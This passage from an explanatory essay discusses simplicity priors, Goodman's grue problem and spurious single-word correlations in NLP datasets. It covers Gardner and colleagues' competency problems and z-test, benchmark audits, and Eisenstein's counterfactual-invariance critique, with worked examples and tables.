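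Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, draws a more limited lesson from the invariance theorem. Complexity theorists study how fast the required time and memory grow as problems get larger, and they mostly ignore fixed overheads. A language that lacks the word "green" might make descriptions ten times as long, or might only need one extra definition, but it would not turn slow growth into exponential growth. That would require a real difference in what the languages can express. Aaronson therefore calls grue a "small-n effect" that matters less as learning problems become more complicated. But he grants that the choice of vocabulary could affect a prediction about the next emerald, and that complexity theory does not solve Goodman's riddle.

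Aaronson is right about the total length of a description, but the odds between two rules depend on the difference between the lengths of their descriptions. A program for s might take a billion bits in any reasonable language. Rule g would still differ from it by one short clause, and the vocabulary determines which rule needs the extra clause.

Another response is to measure length only in "natural" programming languages, which have no built-in bias toward particular complicated strings. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* discusses one test, under which a language is natural if a short program can interpret it on some reference machine that everyone accepts. This excludes a language that stores a huge random number as a single symbol, because the interpreter would have to contain the whole number. It does not exclude language B, because two short definitions can translate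 GRUE and BLEEN. People would also have to agree on the reference machine, and choosing the most natural one would be circular. Hutter called identifying natural machines the most important open problem in the theory of universal induction, and probably the hardest.

### Tying simplicity to measurement

Scorzato tries to limit the choice of language by considering what people can measure. He starts with an extreme version of Goodman's trick, in which someone defines a symbol Ξ so that an entire theory, however complicated, becomes the single equation Ξ = 0. If every definition is acceptable, all theories are equally short. Scorzato therefore requires a theory to list the quantities it treats as directly measurable. He also assumes that a single direct measurement always gives one range of values without gaps. A thermometer might show 20 ± 1 degrees, but not "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1".

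Suppose someone examines a green emerald so close to time t that their clock cannot settle whether t has passed. In terms of color and time, the result is a single region, green at about t. In terms of grue and time, it is two separate regions, grue before t and bleen after t. A single region in these terms would either include combinations that the measurement excludes or leave out some that it allows. An instrument that detected grue directly and just as precisely would require new laws of physics and a new measurable quantity in addition to ordinary color, which would make the grue believer's theory longer.

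Scorzato then defines a theory's complexity as the length of its shortest formulation, in any language, that is logically equivalent and allows the same measurements with the same precision. One of his examples is the joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. The theory needs the extra assumption that everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. A believer could hide this assumption by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except those supposed residents and saying that Ξ-people rarely lie. But to use this concept throughout history and science, the believer would need to know whether each person in every study claimed to have lived in Bielefeld, which researchers have not recorded.

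For emeralds, this breaks the symmetry between green and grue, but only given assumptions about which instruments are possible. Scorzato accepts this and says that people can test such assumptions only together with the rest of a theory. He aims to describe how scientists choose between theories, and does not try to show that simpler theories are more likely to predict correctly. The proposal therefore gives a reason to call green simpler than grue, but not to expect the next emerald to be green. It also doesn't help with the red squares and blue circles, since a camera can record both color and shape, and each can be defined without the other.

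### When the simplest rule is a shortcut

Even if everyone agreed on a language for measuring simplicity, the simplest rule that fits the labels could be an unintended one. In the images of stars and moons that Geirhos and colleagues describe, a program that counts white pixels takes a few lines of code, while one that recognizes a star at any size and position takes many more.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work out when a learner that seeks the shortest description of its data will choose a shortcut. The cost of describing N labels with a given rule is

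total bits = length of the rule + N × average bits per label.

The second term is the storage needed for whatever the rule leaves uncertain about the labels. A short but unreliable rule needs less total storage than a long but reliable one when N is small, and more when N is large.

In photographs like those in Waterbirds, the background matches the bird 95 percent of the time. If landbirds and waterbirds are equally common, encoding each label takes about 0.29 bits on average for someone who knows only the background, and none for someone who can recognize the bird. If the bird rule were 10,000 bits longer than the background rule, it would take about 35,000 photographs before the bird rule needed fewer bits in total, counting both the rule and the labels. If the background matched 99 percent of the time, it would take about 124,000. If the background always matched, the background rule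 would need fewer bits however many photographs the developers collected.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. Networks classified each digit as smaller or greater than 5, and the digit's color was an easier but less reliable clue than its shape. With little data the networks relied on color, and with more data they switched to shape. In another version, the images had watermarks that helped to predict the label but took many bits to memorize. In that version, the networks relied most on shape with medium-sized datasets and switched to the watermarks with larger ones. Across both versions, the dataset sizes at which the networks switched had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes.

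The preference for simplicity worked against the intended rule in the first version and favored it for a while in the second. The formula does not represent what the researchers wanted, and shape was the right feature only because they had defined the task that way.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a related result about inferring what people want from what they do. People's behavior depends on their goals and on how they pursue them, and different combinations can produce the same behavior. A chess player who keeps losing might be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding. They show that neither watching someone in more situations nor adding a reasonable preference for simple explanations is enough to find the right combination. An observer also needs assumptions about what people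 value, which observation alone cannot supply.

If annotators mark the sarcastic film review as positive, they may have been labeling its wording, or they may have meant to label the reviewer's opinion and missed the sarcasm. So even a label for an example that the two tasks would label differently doesn't show which task was intended, unless something is known about the mistakes annotators make.

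### Whether people mean simple rules

Defenders of simplicity can reply that intentions are facts about people, and that people usually mean simple things. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives the example of walking past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. The next number could be 5, if the street uses 1 followed by the primes, but it is natural to expect 4. That is a good guess because people who number houses nearly always count in the ordinary way. Similarly, it is hard to imagine a developer who wants rule g, which takes a whole sentence to state in the vocabulary developers share, whereas "praise" is one word.

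A learner could acquire something like this vocabulary from pretraining on other data. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of complicated but reliable rules, so a network can learn them from fewer examples.

Preferring simple rules is a good reply to grue-like rules, but many ordinary shortcuts are also simple in the shared vocabulary. "Red" is as simple as "square", and "uses complimentary words" is as simple as "liked the film". Other intended rules have a short name but need a long program. "Cancer" is a single word, but a program that recognizes cancer in photographs of skin is much longer than one that detects surgical ink. People often use machine learning because they can name what they want but cannot write a program for it. If every cancerous lesion in the training set has ink around it and no other lesion does, a learner that looks for the shortest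 program will choose the ink. Looking for the shortest English description instead would not settle the choice, because "ink" and "cancer" are both single words and fit the labels equally well.

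## The claim that every single-word correlation is an artifact

When "ink" and "cancer" both fit every label, someone who knows the task has to say which one the hospital meant. For tasks that involve understanding language, Gardner and colleagues propose a rule that would answer part of this question for every dataset. They argue that the intended feature can never be a single word, so any correlation between one word and the label is an artifact. If they are right, people who build datasets can find many unintended cues by counting words, without arguing about each one.

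### Competency problems

Gardner and colleagues represent a text in the same way as the spam filter that Domingos describes, with a feature x_i that is 1 or 0 for each word of the vocabulary. The label y is also 1 or 0. A competency problem is a task in which

p(y = 1 | x_i = 1) = 0.5 for every feature i.

Someone who knows only that a text contains a certain word then has at best a 50% chance of guessing its label correctly. Four equally common film reviews show how this is possible.

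| Review | Contains "not" | Contains "good" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film is good | no | yes | positive |
| The film is not good | yes | yes | negative |
| The film is bad | no | no | negative |
| The film is not bad | yes | no | positive |

Half of the reviews that contain "good" are positive, and the same is true of "not" and "bad". A program that uses only one of these words is right half the time, but the words together determine every label.

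The definition rests on the premise that people understand language by combining many pieces of meaning, each of which reveals little about the whole. Gardner and colleagues use the example of "amazing" in film reviews. A reviewer can write "It's amazing that anyone paid for this", so a competent speaker who knows that such sentences exist won't judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues conclude that "all simple correlations between input features and output labels are spurious". In their view, a model that exploits these correlations has learned about people's habits rather than how words form meanings. They took the definition's name from the linguistic term "competence", which they use to mean the ability to understand essentially any well-formed sentence in one's native language.

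This account of the task comes from a theory about what speakers can do, and nobody could infer it from a collection of reviews. In real reviews, "amazing" usually appears in praise. Gardner and colleagues grant that this makes the word a useful cue if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately, but they call it a red herring if the goal is to build a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. The same labeled reviews could serve either goal, but the definition of a competency problem applies only to the second.

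A dataset for the second goal would need as many negative reviews containing "amazing" as positive ones, although reviewers seldom use the word in negative reviews. Roy Schwartz and Gabriel Stanovsky have objected that balancing words in this way removes knowledge that a task needs.

The assumption is easier to accept for natural language inference. In this task, a program reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The answer depends on the relation between the two sentences, so a word like "cat" or "sleeping" in one of them is suspicious if it predicts the answer. Researchers already regarded such cues as flaws before 2021. Gardner and colleagues extended this view to sentiment and to language understanding in general.

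### How a small bias becomes a detectable artifact

People writing examples for a competency problem may find it slightly easier to put "amazing" in a positive review than a negative one. Gardner and colleagues model this as rejection sampling. A person thinks of an example from an unbiased source. If it contains "amazing" and has label 0 (negative), the person discards it with probability r and starts again. They claim only that the resulting datasets would look much like real ones, not that anyone really works this way.

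Let f be the share of unbiased examples that contain the word. Half of these have label 1. There are two ways to end up with an example that has both the word and label 1. The first draft may have both, with probability f/2. Or the first draft may have the word and label 0, the person may discard it, and a later draft may have both. This gives

P(word and label 1) = f/2 + (fr/2) × P(word and label 1),

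so P(word and label 1) = f/(2 − fr). The same reasoning for all examples that contain the word, with either label, gives

P(word) = f/2 + f(1 − r)/2 + (fr/2) × P(word),

so P(word) = f(2 − r)/(2 − fr). Dividing the first result by the second gives

p(label 1 | word) = 1/(2 − r).

The frequency f cancels out, and the size of the dataset does not appear. If r = 0.1 and 2,000 drafts contain "amazing", half of them positive, the person discards about 100 of the 1,000 negative drafts. Of the 1,900 that remain, 1,000 are positive, or 52.6 percent. If the person writes ten times as many examples with the same bias, the share is still about 52.6 percent.

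To detect such a bias, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test. For a word that occurs n times, with a share p̂ of those occurrences under a given label, they calculate

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the share without any bias, 0.5 for two labels. The z-score is the number of standard deviations between the observed share and p₀. A vocabulary of 28,000 words calls for a strict threshold, because testing each word at the 1 percent level would flag about 280 words by chance alone. They therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.01 by the number of words tested. The resulting threshold is a z-score of about 4.96.

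Under the rejection model, the expected z-score is r√n/(2 − r). For r = 0.1 this is about 0.053 × √n, which reaches the threshold of 4.96 at about 8,900 occurrences. A word that occurs that often would cross the threshold about half the time, since chance can push its score up or down.

| Probability of discarding, r | Share with label 1 | Occurrences at which the expected z-score reaches 4.96 |
|---|---|---|
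| 0.01 | 50.3% | about 970,000 |
| 0.1 | 52.6% | about 8,900 |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | about 220 |
| 0.9 | 90.9% | about 37 |

The paper's formula for the variance of p̂ has an error. The binomial formula p(1 − p)/n gives (1 − r)/((2 − r)²n), but the printed version squares the whole fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)² before dividing by n. With no bias, the printed formula gives 1/(16n) instead of 1/(4n), which halves the standard deviation. The error doesn't affect the test, which uses p₀(1 − p₀)/n.

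As the table shows, even a tiny bias becomes statistically significant in a large enough dataset, but a word that goes with the positive label 50.3 percent of the time is almost useless as a cue. The number of words above the significance threshold therefore depends on the size of the dataset as well as on how biased its makers were. Gardner and colleagues, for example, found many fewer significant words in a random sample of about a quarter of one dataset than in the full dataset.

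### Two older datasets

That dataset was the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, from 2015. Online workers read photo captions and wrote three new captions for each: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. With three labels, p₀ is 1/3.

Earlier researchers looked for artifacts in SNLI using pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a label occurs with a word to how often it occurs overall. When labels are balanced, this measure ranks words only by p̂, the share of a word's occurrences that have the label. A word that occurs only once gets the highest possible rank, so the researchers had to choose cutoffs for rare words. With the z-test, the share needed to cross the threshold falls as a word becomes more common. A word that occurs 100 times needs about 57 percent of its occurrences to have the same label, but one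 that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36 percent.

Gardner and colleagues found many more words with statistically significant correlations than the earlier method would suggest. Some were familiar, such as "nobody", which nearly always appeared with the contradiction label. But "for" and "to" had the highest z-scores for neutral, and "there" had the highest for entailment. These common words appear with those labels only slightly more than one third of the time, and few people would have thought to look at them.

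They also studied the classic grammar problem of deciding whether a prepositional phrase belongs with the verb or the noun before it. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" belongs with "ate", but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" belongs with "spaghetti". The features were pairs of a verb and a preposition, such as "ate" and "with", and the label was "verb" or "noun". The sentences came from the English Web Treebank, a collection of web texts that linguists have marked up with grammatical structure.

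In 2020, researchers led by Matt Gardner edited some sentences from this collection and found that models often failed to get both the original and the edited versions right. Many of the verb-preposition pairs in those sentences turned out to be above or near the significance threshold. Gardner and colleagues suggest that the models may have relied on the pairs, but didn't test this.

### What models did with single words

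A significant correlation in a dataset does no harm if models don't use it. To find out whether models use such correlations, Gardner and colleagues tested ALBERT-base trained on SNLI and RoBERTa-base trained on RTE, an inference dataset with about a hundredth as many examples as SNLI. Both are small language models that are now long out of date.

They gave each model single words in two inputs, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise. They averaged the probabilities that the model gave to a label for the two inputs. They then compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores for that label and the 50 with the lowest, using only words that occurred at least 20 times.

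| Model and dataset | Label | Extra probability for high-scoring words |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, RTE | entailment | +2.2 points |
| ALBERT-base, SNLI | entailment | +14.7 points |
| ALBERT-base, SNLI | neutral | +7.9 points |
| ALBERT-base, SNLI | contradiction | +12.5 points |

The experiment is good evidence that the models learned the correlations, at least to some degree, but it doesn't show how many of their answers to ordinary inputs the correlations changed. Gardner and colleagues caution that a one-word input is very unnatural and may not show how a model treats the word in a full sentence. They chose such inputs because replacing words in real sentences would have turned most of those sentences into nonsense. They attribute the smaller effect for RTE to the dataset's size, which is plausible, but the experiment also used different models for the two datasets.

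### Where the correlations come from

One cause is priming, in which something a person has just read influences what they write. The workers on a dataset usually read the same instructions, so the same examples can prime them all. Gardner and colleagues point to DROP and ROPES, two reading-comprehension datasets where common patterns come from the instructions.

Workers also take shortcuts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes several in SNLI. The easiest way to write a false caption is to negate the original, so that a boy in a large pool becomes "Nobody is in a pool". Every SNLI example with the phrase "nobody is" is labeled contradiction. To write a true caption, workers often replaced a specific noun with a general one, such as "a human" or "an animal". For a caption that might be true, they added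 something the photo couldn't show, with phrases like "going to" or "waiting for".

These habits reflect how workers did the job, and the task did not require them. "Nobody is asleep" follows from "Everyone is dancing", so workers could have used "nobody" in true captions too.

Language models given the same job produce even stronger correlations. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and had each write new hypotheses for a third of the original training premises. They then trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. A classifier based on BERT, an older language model, was right 72 percent of the time on SNLI and 86 to 96 percent on the machine-written versions, compared with about 33 percent for guessing.

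Some of the words that predict a label appear to come directly from the prompt. Its example of a neutral hypothesis contained "Someone" and "catch", and both words became strong predictors of the neutral label in Llama's dataset. All 4,092 occurrences of "Someone" in that dataset were in examples labeled neutral.

Other words seem to reflect the models' own habits. When GPT-4 wrote false captions, it often described people swimming, and it used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. In its dataset, "swimming" occurs 16,281 times, 92 percent of them in contradictions. The formula above gives a z-score of almost 160. *WANLI* (2022), which describes an inference dataset made by people working with GPT-3, also reports correlations. Apart from "not" and "no", they mostly involve different words from those in an earlier dataset. Some of these words, such as "second" and "was",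 are harder to explain.

Hiring more people helps only if their biases differ. In the rejection model, one person might discard negative examples with "amazing" and another positive ones, so their biases would partly cancel. But shared biases don't cancel, whether they come from society, ordinary word use or the same instructions. Gardner and colleagues therefore recommend reducing priming, for example by prompting workers with images instead of text or giving them randomly chosen words to include.

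### Repairing a dataset by editing or filtering

Builders can also try to repair a dataset after collecting it. One method is to take existing examples, make small changes to them and label the results again. Gardner and colleagues work out when the edited examples will be free of single-word correlations. Their formula uses two quantities for each word. Among edited texts that contain the word, s is the probability that the edit changed the label, and e is the probability that the editor added the word. If the original bias is r, the share of these texts with label 1 is

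[1 − r(s − es + e/2)] / (2 − r).

This equals one half exactly when r = 0, e = 1 or s = 1/2. If r = 0, there was no bias to remove. For e to be 1 for every word, editors would have to add each word to texts that lacked it and never leave a word in place, which is infeasible for ordinary language. That leaves s = 1/2, which means changing the label half the time.

Suppose editors leave "amazing" in place in the 1,000 positive and 900 negative reviews that contain it. If they change the label of half the reviews in each group, 500 + 450 = 950 of the 1,900 reviews are positive, exactly half. If they change every label, 900 are positive and 1,000 are negative, which reverses the bias.

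The formula assumes that the features are independent of one another and that changes to the label are unrelated to which words the editor changes. Real editing often breaks the second assumption. The obvious way to make a negative review positive is to add a word like "amazing", and an editor who does this repeatedly creates a new correlation. Gardner and colleagues say that nobody could meet their assumptions with human edits, so they offer the result as a guideline that editors should aim to change the label about half the time and builders should keep checking the word statistics as edited examples come in. Sarthak Jain pointed out an error in the proof in the conference version of the paper, and the conditions above come from the corrected version.

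They compared the guideline with edits from the 2020 project. For BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the median value of s across words was 0.429, close to one half. Many words in the original questions had significant correlations, but almost none did in the edited ones. For film reviews from IMDb, the editors had changed the label every time, so s was 1, and the edited reviews had about the same pattern of correlations as the originals. This fits the theory, although two datasets can't rule out other explanations.

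Editing examples also helps in choosing among rules that fit the same labels. In a language with thousands of words, a random sample will almost never contain two texts that differ by a single word, so it gives little evidence of how often changing one word should change the label. In the four short reviews, adding or removing "not" always changes the label. A learner biased toward simple rules may choose one in which changing a single word seldom changes the label, and that rule may fit the sample perfectly. Gardner and colleagues note that edited examples fill in some of these neighboring texts. The edited examples can separate rules that the original examples could not, as the blue square did in the earlier grid.

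Another way to repair a dataset is to remove examples. Dataset Cartography, a 2020 method, tracks a model's confidence in each example's label during training and classifies examples as ambiguous if that confidence fluctuates most. Its developers found that models trained only on these examples generalized better. Gardner and colleagues took the ambiguous examples from SNLI, balanced their labels and compared them with a random sample of the same size. The ambiguous set had far fewer words that correlated significantly with a label, with reductions in both mild and extreme correlations.

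They see this as support for treating every single-word correlation as a problem. The evidence is suggestive, but the ambiguous examples also differ from the rest in other ways, any of which could explain the better generalization. Another problem is that filtering out the biased examples could remove "nobody" from the dataset almost entirely, since nearly every example with the word is a contradiction.

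### What counts as a simple feature

The definition of a competency problem depends on which features count as simple. Gardner and colleagues use single words and call this uncontroversial, but they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary and that builders might also want to control for more complex features. The requirement that features be uninformative cannot extend to all features, because a complete text is supposed to determine its label. Extending it even to pairs of words would exclude the sensible task in the four reviews, where "good" without "not" always means a positive label.

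Goodman's symmetry applies here too. Someone could replace the "good" column in the table with one that records whether exactly one of "not" and "good" appears. The new column would match the label in every row, so a single feature would now be enough to predict the label. One could reasonably reply that people build sentences from words, while the new column is artificial. Like the premise about competence, this reply relies on knowledge of language that the labels don't contain.

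A more awkward exception in the grammar study is the pair "have" and "of", which is almost perfectly correlated with the label "noun". In "I have a copy of the book", for example, "of the book" attaches to the noun "copy". Gardner and colleagues say this pair is not an artifact, because "of" can attach to "have" only in archaic or unusual constructions. They are surely right about the grammar. But the z-test gives the pair a high score, as it does real artifacts, and they could exempt it only because they know English.

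This weakens the claim that all simple correlations are spurious. The test can show that a correlation is unlikely to be chance, but concluding that it came from biased collection requires assuming that an unbiased source would have none. "Have" and "of" would be correlated in any unbiased collection of English sentences. Other features might be too, and *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) argues that identifying harmful correlations requires knowledge of the subject.

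### How benchmark builders use the idea

In 2025 and 2026, some benchmark builders used the z-test or similar checks, mostly to reduce correlations rather than eliminate them all. *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) applied the z-test to a benchmark of 5,400 multiple-choice questions about what characters in a conversation think and feel. Two language models played the characters and wrote down their private thoughts, which became the correct answers. The wrong options were other thoughts by the same character, so that right and wrong options would have a similar style. Words with a significant correlation made up 1.16 percent of the vocabulary of the options, compared with 3.34, 4.49 and 6.04 percent in three other benchmarks.

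These percentages are hard to interpret. Shinoda and colleagues used a threshold of 1.96 and mention no correction for testing many words. At that threshold, chance alone would make about 5 percent of common words count as biased. Rare words often can't reach the threshold. With four options per question, a word that appears only in wrong options needs 12 occurrences to reach it. The figures therefore depend partly on how often words recur in each benchmark.

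The test also examines only one word at a time, so it can't detect cues such as how many words an option shares with the question. A simple program that picked the option with the most shared words scored 36.8 percent on the new benchmark, where guessing would score 25 percent and people scored 87.3 percent.

Shinoda and colleagues also used the same test to check that the different personalities they had given the characters affected what the characters thought. Characters meant to be neurotic often used the word "worried", and those meant not to be neurotic often used "happy". Shinoda and colleagues wanted these significant correlations between words and labels.

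Ermilov (2026), in *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience*, balanced words without using the z-test. A language model wrote the 505 questions, and in the first version "always" appeared 49 times, only in wrong answers, while "may" appeared 13 times, only in right ones. Ermilov added "may" to 13 wrong answers and replaced "always" with "invariably", "necessarily" and "inherently". The replacements also appeared only in wrong answers, so anyone could still exploit the pattern by avoiding absolute words.

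The replacement also makes the problem harder to detect by testing single words. A word that occurs 49 times, always in wrong answers, has a z-score of about −4.0. If three synonyms shared those occurrences equally, each would score only about −2.3, though the group would be just as informative. Ermilov reports the remaining bias and argues that it shouldn't affect comparisons between models, because all of them face the same questions. This assumes that the models all exploit the bias equally well.

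Many current benchmarks have no training set from which a model could learn an artifact. *M-GATE* (2026) presents a test in which models judge whether sentences in 30 languages contain errors. The test balances sentence length between the two labels, but in some languages length still predicts the label fairly well. The paper argues that this does little harm because a model sees one sentence at a time, without labeled examples, and so cannot learn the pattern. In the four languages with the strongest correlations, it found that no model did consistently better on sentences where length predicted the right answer.

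This is a good argument about correlations peculiar to one dataset. It wouldn't apply to "amazing", since a model can learn from ordinary text that the word usually goes with praise and bring that knowledge to any benchmark. *M-GATE* accounts for this kind of possibility by checking whether models already had a preference based on length.

Recent audits of datasets show how widely single-word cues can spread. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a popular collection of real and fake news. A simple classifier that adds up weights for individual words reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The 20 most heavily weighted words included "said", "image", "getty" and four days of the week, some of which look like traces of photo credits and newsroom style. Removing the 1,000 most heavily weighted words lowered the score only to 0.93, so turning this collection into a competency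 problem by deleting words would take many more deletions.

*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) studies datasets for telling machine-written text from human writing. It treats a formatting difference as an artifact because the difference came from how people processed the texts, not from machine writing itself. It recommends that dataset builders standardize formatting and publish a score for how well surface form predicts the label. *UNMASK* (2026) also goes beyond counting correlations. In the system it describes, a language model reads texts without their labels and proposes patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task. To do this, the language model needs some idea of what the task requires.

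## The objection that only knowledge of the task separates good cues from bad

Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both appear more often with positive labels than with negative ones in a collection of restaurant reviews. Under the test that Gardner and colleagues propose, both correlations are artifacts. Eisenstein objects that the two words differ in important ways. We can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but it is much harder to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as criticism. Replacing "pizza" with "soup" in "The pizza was amazing" also doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

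The second difference concerns counterfactual invariance. A label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing the feature, while holding the rest of the input fixed, would not change the label. The term comes from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, who apply it to a program's predictions. A program f is counterfactually invariant to a property Z if

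f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

where X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had the value z. Swapping "tasty Mexican food" for "tasty Indian food", for example, should leave the predicted sentiment the same. To find out how this idea relates to single-word correlations, Eisenstein uses a grammar so small that every probability can be worked out by hand.

### Pizza, sushi and the word "isn't"

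Each review in the grammar has a food, a linking verb and an adjective, as in "The pizza is delicious". The verb is plain ("is") or negated ("isn't"), and the adjective is positive or negative. In the simplest version, a review is positive if it combines a plain verb with a positive adjective or a negated verb with a negative adjective, and negative otherwise.

The grammar first picks a food and a sentiment together, with probabilities that depend on a number α between −1 and 1.

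| | Positive review | Negative review |
|---|---|---|
| **Pizza** | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| **Sushi** | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If α is 0.4, 35 percent of all reviews praise pizza and 15 percent criticize it, so 70 percent of pizza reviews are positive. But swapping "pizza" and "sushi" never changes a review's sentiment. Food and sentiment are correlated only because these reviewers happen to like pizza.

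The grammar then generates the verb and the adjective. Suppose 10 percent of both positive and negative reviews use a negated verb. Of 100 positive reviews, 90 are like "The pizza is delicious" and 10 are like "The pizza isn't bad". Of 100 negative reviews, 90 are like "The pizza is bad" and 10 are like "The pizza isn't delicious". The verb alone gives no information about the sentiment, but 90 of the 100 reviews with a positive adjective are positive.

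Someone could make the adjective uninformative by changing the negative reviews so that 90 of the 100 say "isn't delicious". Positive adjectives would then be equally common in both classes, but 90 percent of the reviews with a negated verb would be negative. The table shows these two cases and two others, assuming equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

| Positive reviews with a negated verb | Negative reviews with a negated verb | Chance that a review with a negated verb is positive | Chance that a review with a positive adjective is positive |
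|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 10% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The verb and the adjective are both uninformative only when negated and plain verbs are equally common in both classes, as in the last row. Yet in every row, changing either one reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that some features can correlate with the label without affecting it, as the food does, and that others can affect the label without correlating with it, as the verb and the adjective do in the last row.

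Eisenstein's model has a second label, the food under review. If the task is to identify the food, "pizza" is the right cue and "delicious" is misleading. With α at 0.4 and negated verbs in 10 percent of each class, 66 percent of the reviews with a positive adjective are about pizza. Both tasks use the same reviews, so no one can tell from the reviews alone which word is the bad cue.

### Why almost every word correlates with the label

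The three parts of the review are all uninformative about sentiment only if three conditions hold, and Eisenstein considers each less plausible than the one before. Reviewers must like pizza and sushi equally, use negated verbs equally often in praise and in criticism, and say "isn't delicious" about bad food as often as they say "is delicious" about good food. The third condition fails if people prefer to say "bad" when they mean bad, and it would be odd to call that preference a bias. Eisenstein therefore thinks Gardner and colleagues are too narrow in attributing such correlations to bias and priming.

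A larger grammar has more conditions. If reviewers can also write "hardly delicious" or "could have been delicious", the frequencies of these phrases have to balance too. Each condition requires exact equality between quantities that could take many values, so the more conditions there are, the less likely they are all to hold. Eisenstein concludes that full independence will be vanishingly rare in realistic language.

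If nearly every word correlates with the label, dataset builders can't use a list of correlations to decide which ones to worry about. Eisenstein argues that they should focus on words that correlate with the label but could be changed without affecting it. Finding these words takes knowledge of the task. Few people could write down everything that determines the sentiment of a film review, but most know that swapping one actor's name for another shouldn't change it, even if some actors mostly appear in good films. Eisenstein's central claim is that without such knowledge there can be "no meaningful definition of spuriousness or robustness".

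Eisenstein also gives a reason to expect these correlations to fail. How often people use words tends to vary more between settings than what the words mean. Reviewers in another city may prefer sushi, which would make α negative, but the correlation for "amazing" would reverse only if the word changed its meaning.

Some cues predict an outcome reliably without causing it, although it is sensible to expect such cues to fail. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Shining a lamp on the sea would not move the tide, but a program that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do fairly well as long as the moon continued to affect both. To judge whether a cue will remain reliable, people need to know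 what produces the correlation and whether that is likely to change.

### Which came first, the text or the label

Testing for counterfactual invariance also requires knowledge that the data don't contain. Nobody can observe the review that the same person would have written about a different film. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out the pattern that an invariant program's predictions must show in ordinary data, and found that this pattern depends on what causes what.

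In one example, a program predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review and should ignore the film's genre. The reviewer's opinion comes first and shapes the text, so the predictions for films with the same true rating must have the same distribution in every genre. In another example, a program predicts how many readers will vote a product review "helpful" and should ignore whether the review is favorable. Here the text comes first and influences the votes. Favorable reviews might get more votes because people who buy books are both more cheerful and more generous with votes. If so, the predictions must have the same distribution for favorable and unfavorable reviews, without first grouping the reviews by their true votes.

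These two requirements usually conflict. Veitch and colleagues warn that training a program to meet the wrong one can throw away useful information or fail to make the program invariant. Even a program that meets the right one may not be invariant.

It is not always clear which case applies. Eisenstein notes that a sentiment label can stand for the writer's opinion, which causes the text, or for an annotator's judgment, which the text causes. The sarcastic film review could have a different label in each case. Veitch and colleagues say that each analyst has to judge whether a correlation is spurious for a particular use. Using a film's genre to predict sentiment, for example, may be reasonable in one application but not another.

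### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

Eisenstein admits that negation poses a problem for both criteria. One of the main reasons researchers became interested in artifacts was the discovery that words like "not" predict the contradiction label in inference datasets. Many people would also say that a program that treats "isn't" as a sign of a bad review has learned something worse than one that treats "delicious" as a sign of a good one. But in the toy grammar, changing either the verb or the adjective reverses the sentiment, and dataset builders could balance either one.

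Eisenstein suggests that the difference between good and bad cues might appear only across many tasks, if we prefer each feature to bear directly on just a few labels. "Delicious" matters mainly for sentiment, whereas "not" can change the answer to almost any question about a text. Nobody could apply this idea by looking at a single dataset.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, put negation in a category of its own. They use two quantities from the study of causation. For a feature x and a label y,

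probability of necessity = P(the label would no longer be y if x were replaced | the example has x and label y),

probability of sufficiency = P(the label would become y if x were added | the example has neither x nor label y).

The name "Spielberg" in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, because adding or replacing it doesn't change the sentiment. Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant. The word "not" is necessary for the contradiction label in some examples, but it isn't sufficient in general. "The gap will not grow" contradicts the premise that the gap will grow, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. But many sentences that contain "not" don't contradict their premise.

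To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature with something else that fit the context, then labeled the results themselves. From only 20 examples, they estimated a necessity of 0.8 for negation words and 0.7 for word overlap, where most words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. For two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, the estimate was 0.

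They define a feature as spurious to the extent that its sufficiency falls short of 1, and concede that this may make every feature of language spurious. The formula can also make a feature seem less spurious than it is. Of the four short reviews in the previous section, only "The film is good" is positive and lacks "not". Adding "not" makes it negative, so the sufficiency of "not" for the negative label is 1, even though half of the reviews with "not" are positive. The formula leaves out "The film is bad" because it is already negative, although adding "not" would make it positive. The problem is smaller in natural language inference, where adding "not" to a neutral hypothesis usually leaves it neutral.

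### Experiments on the two kinds of feature

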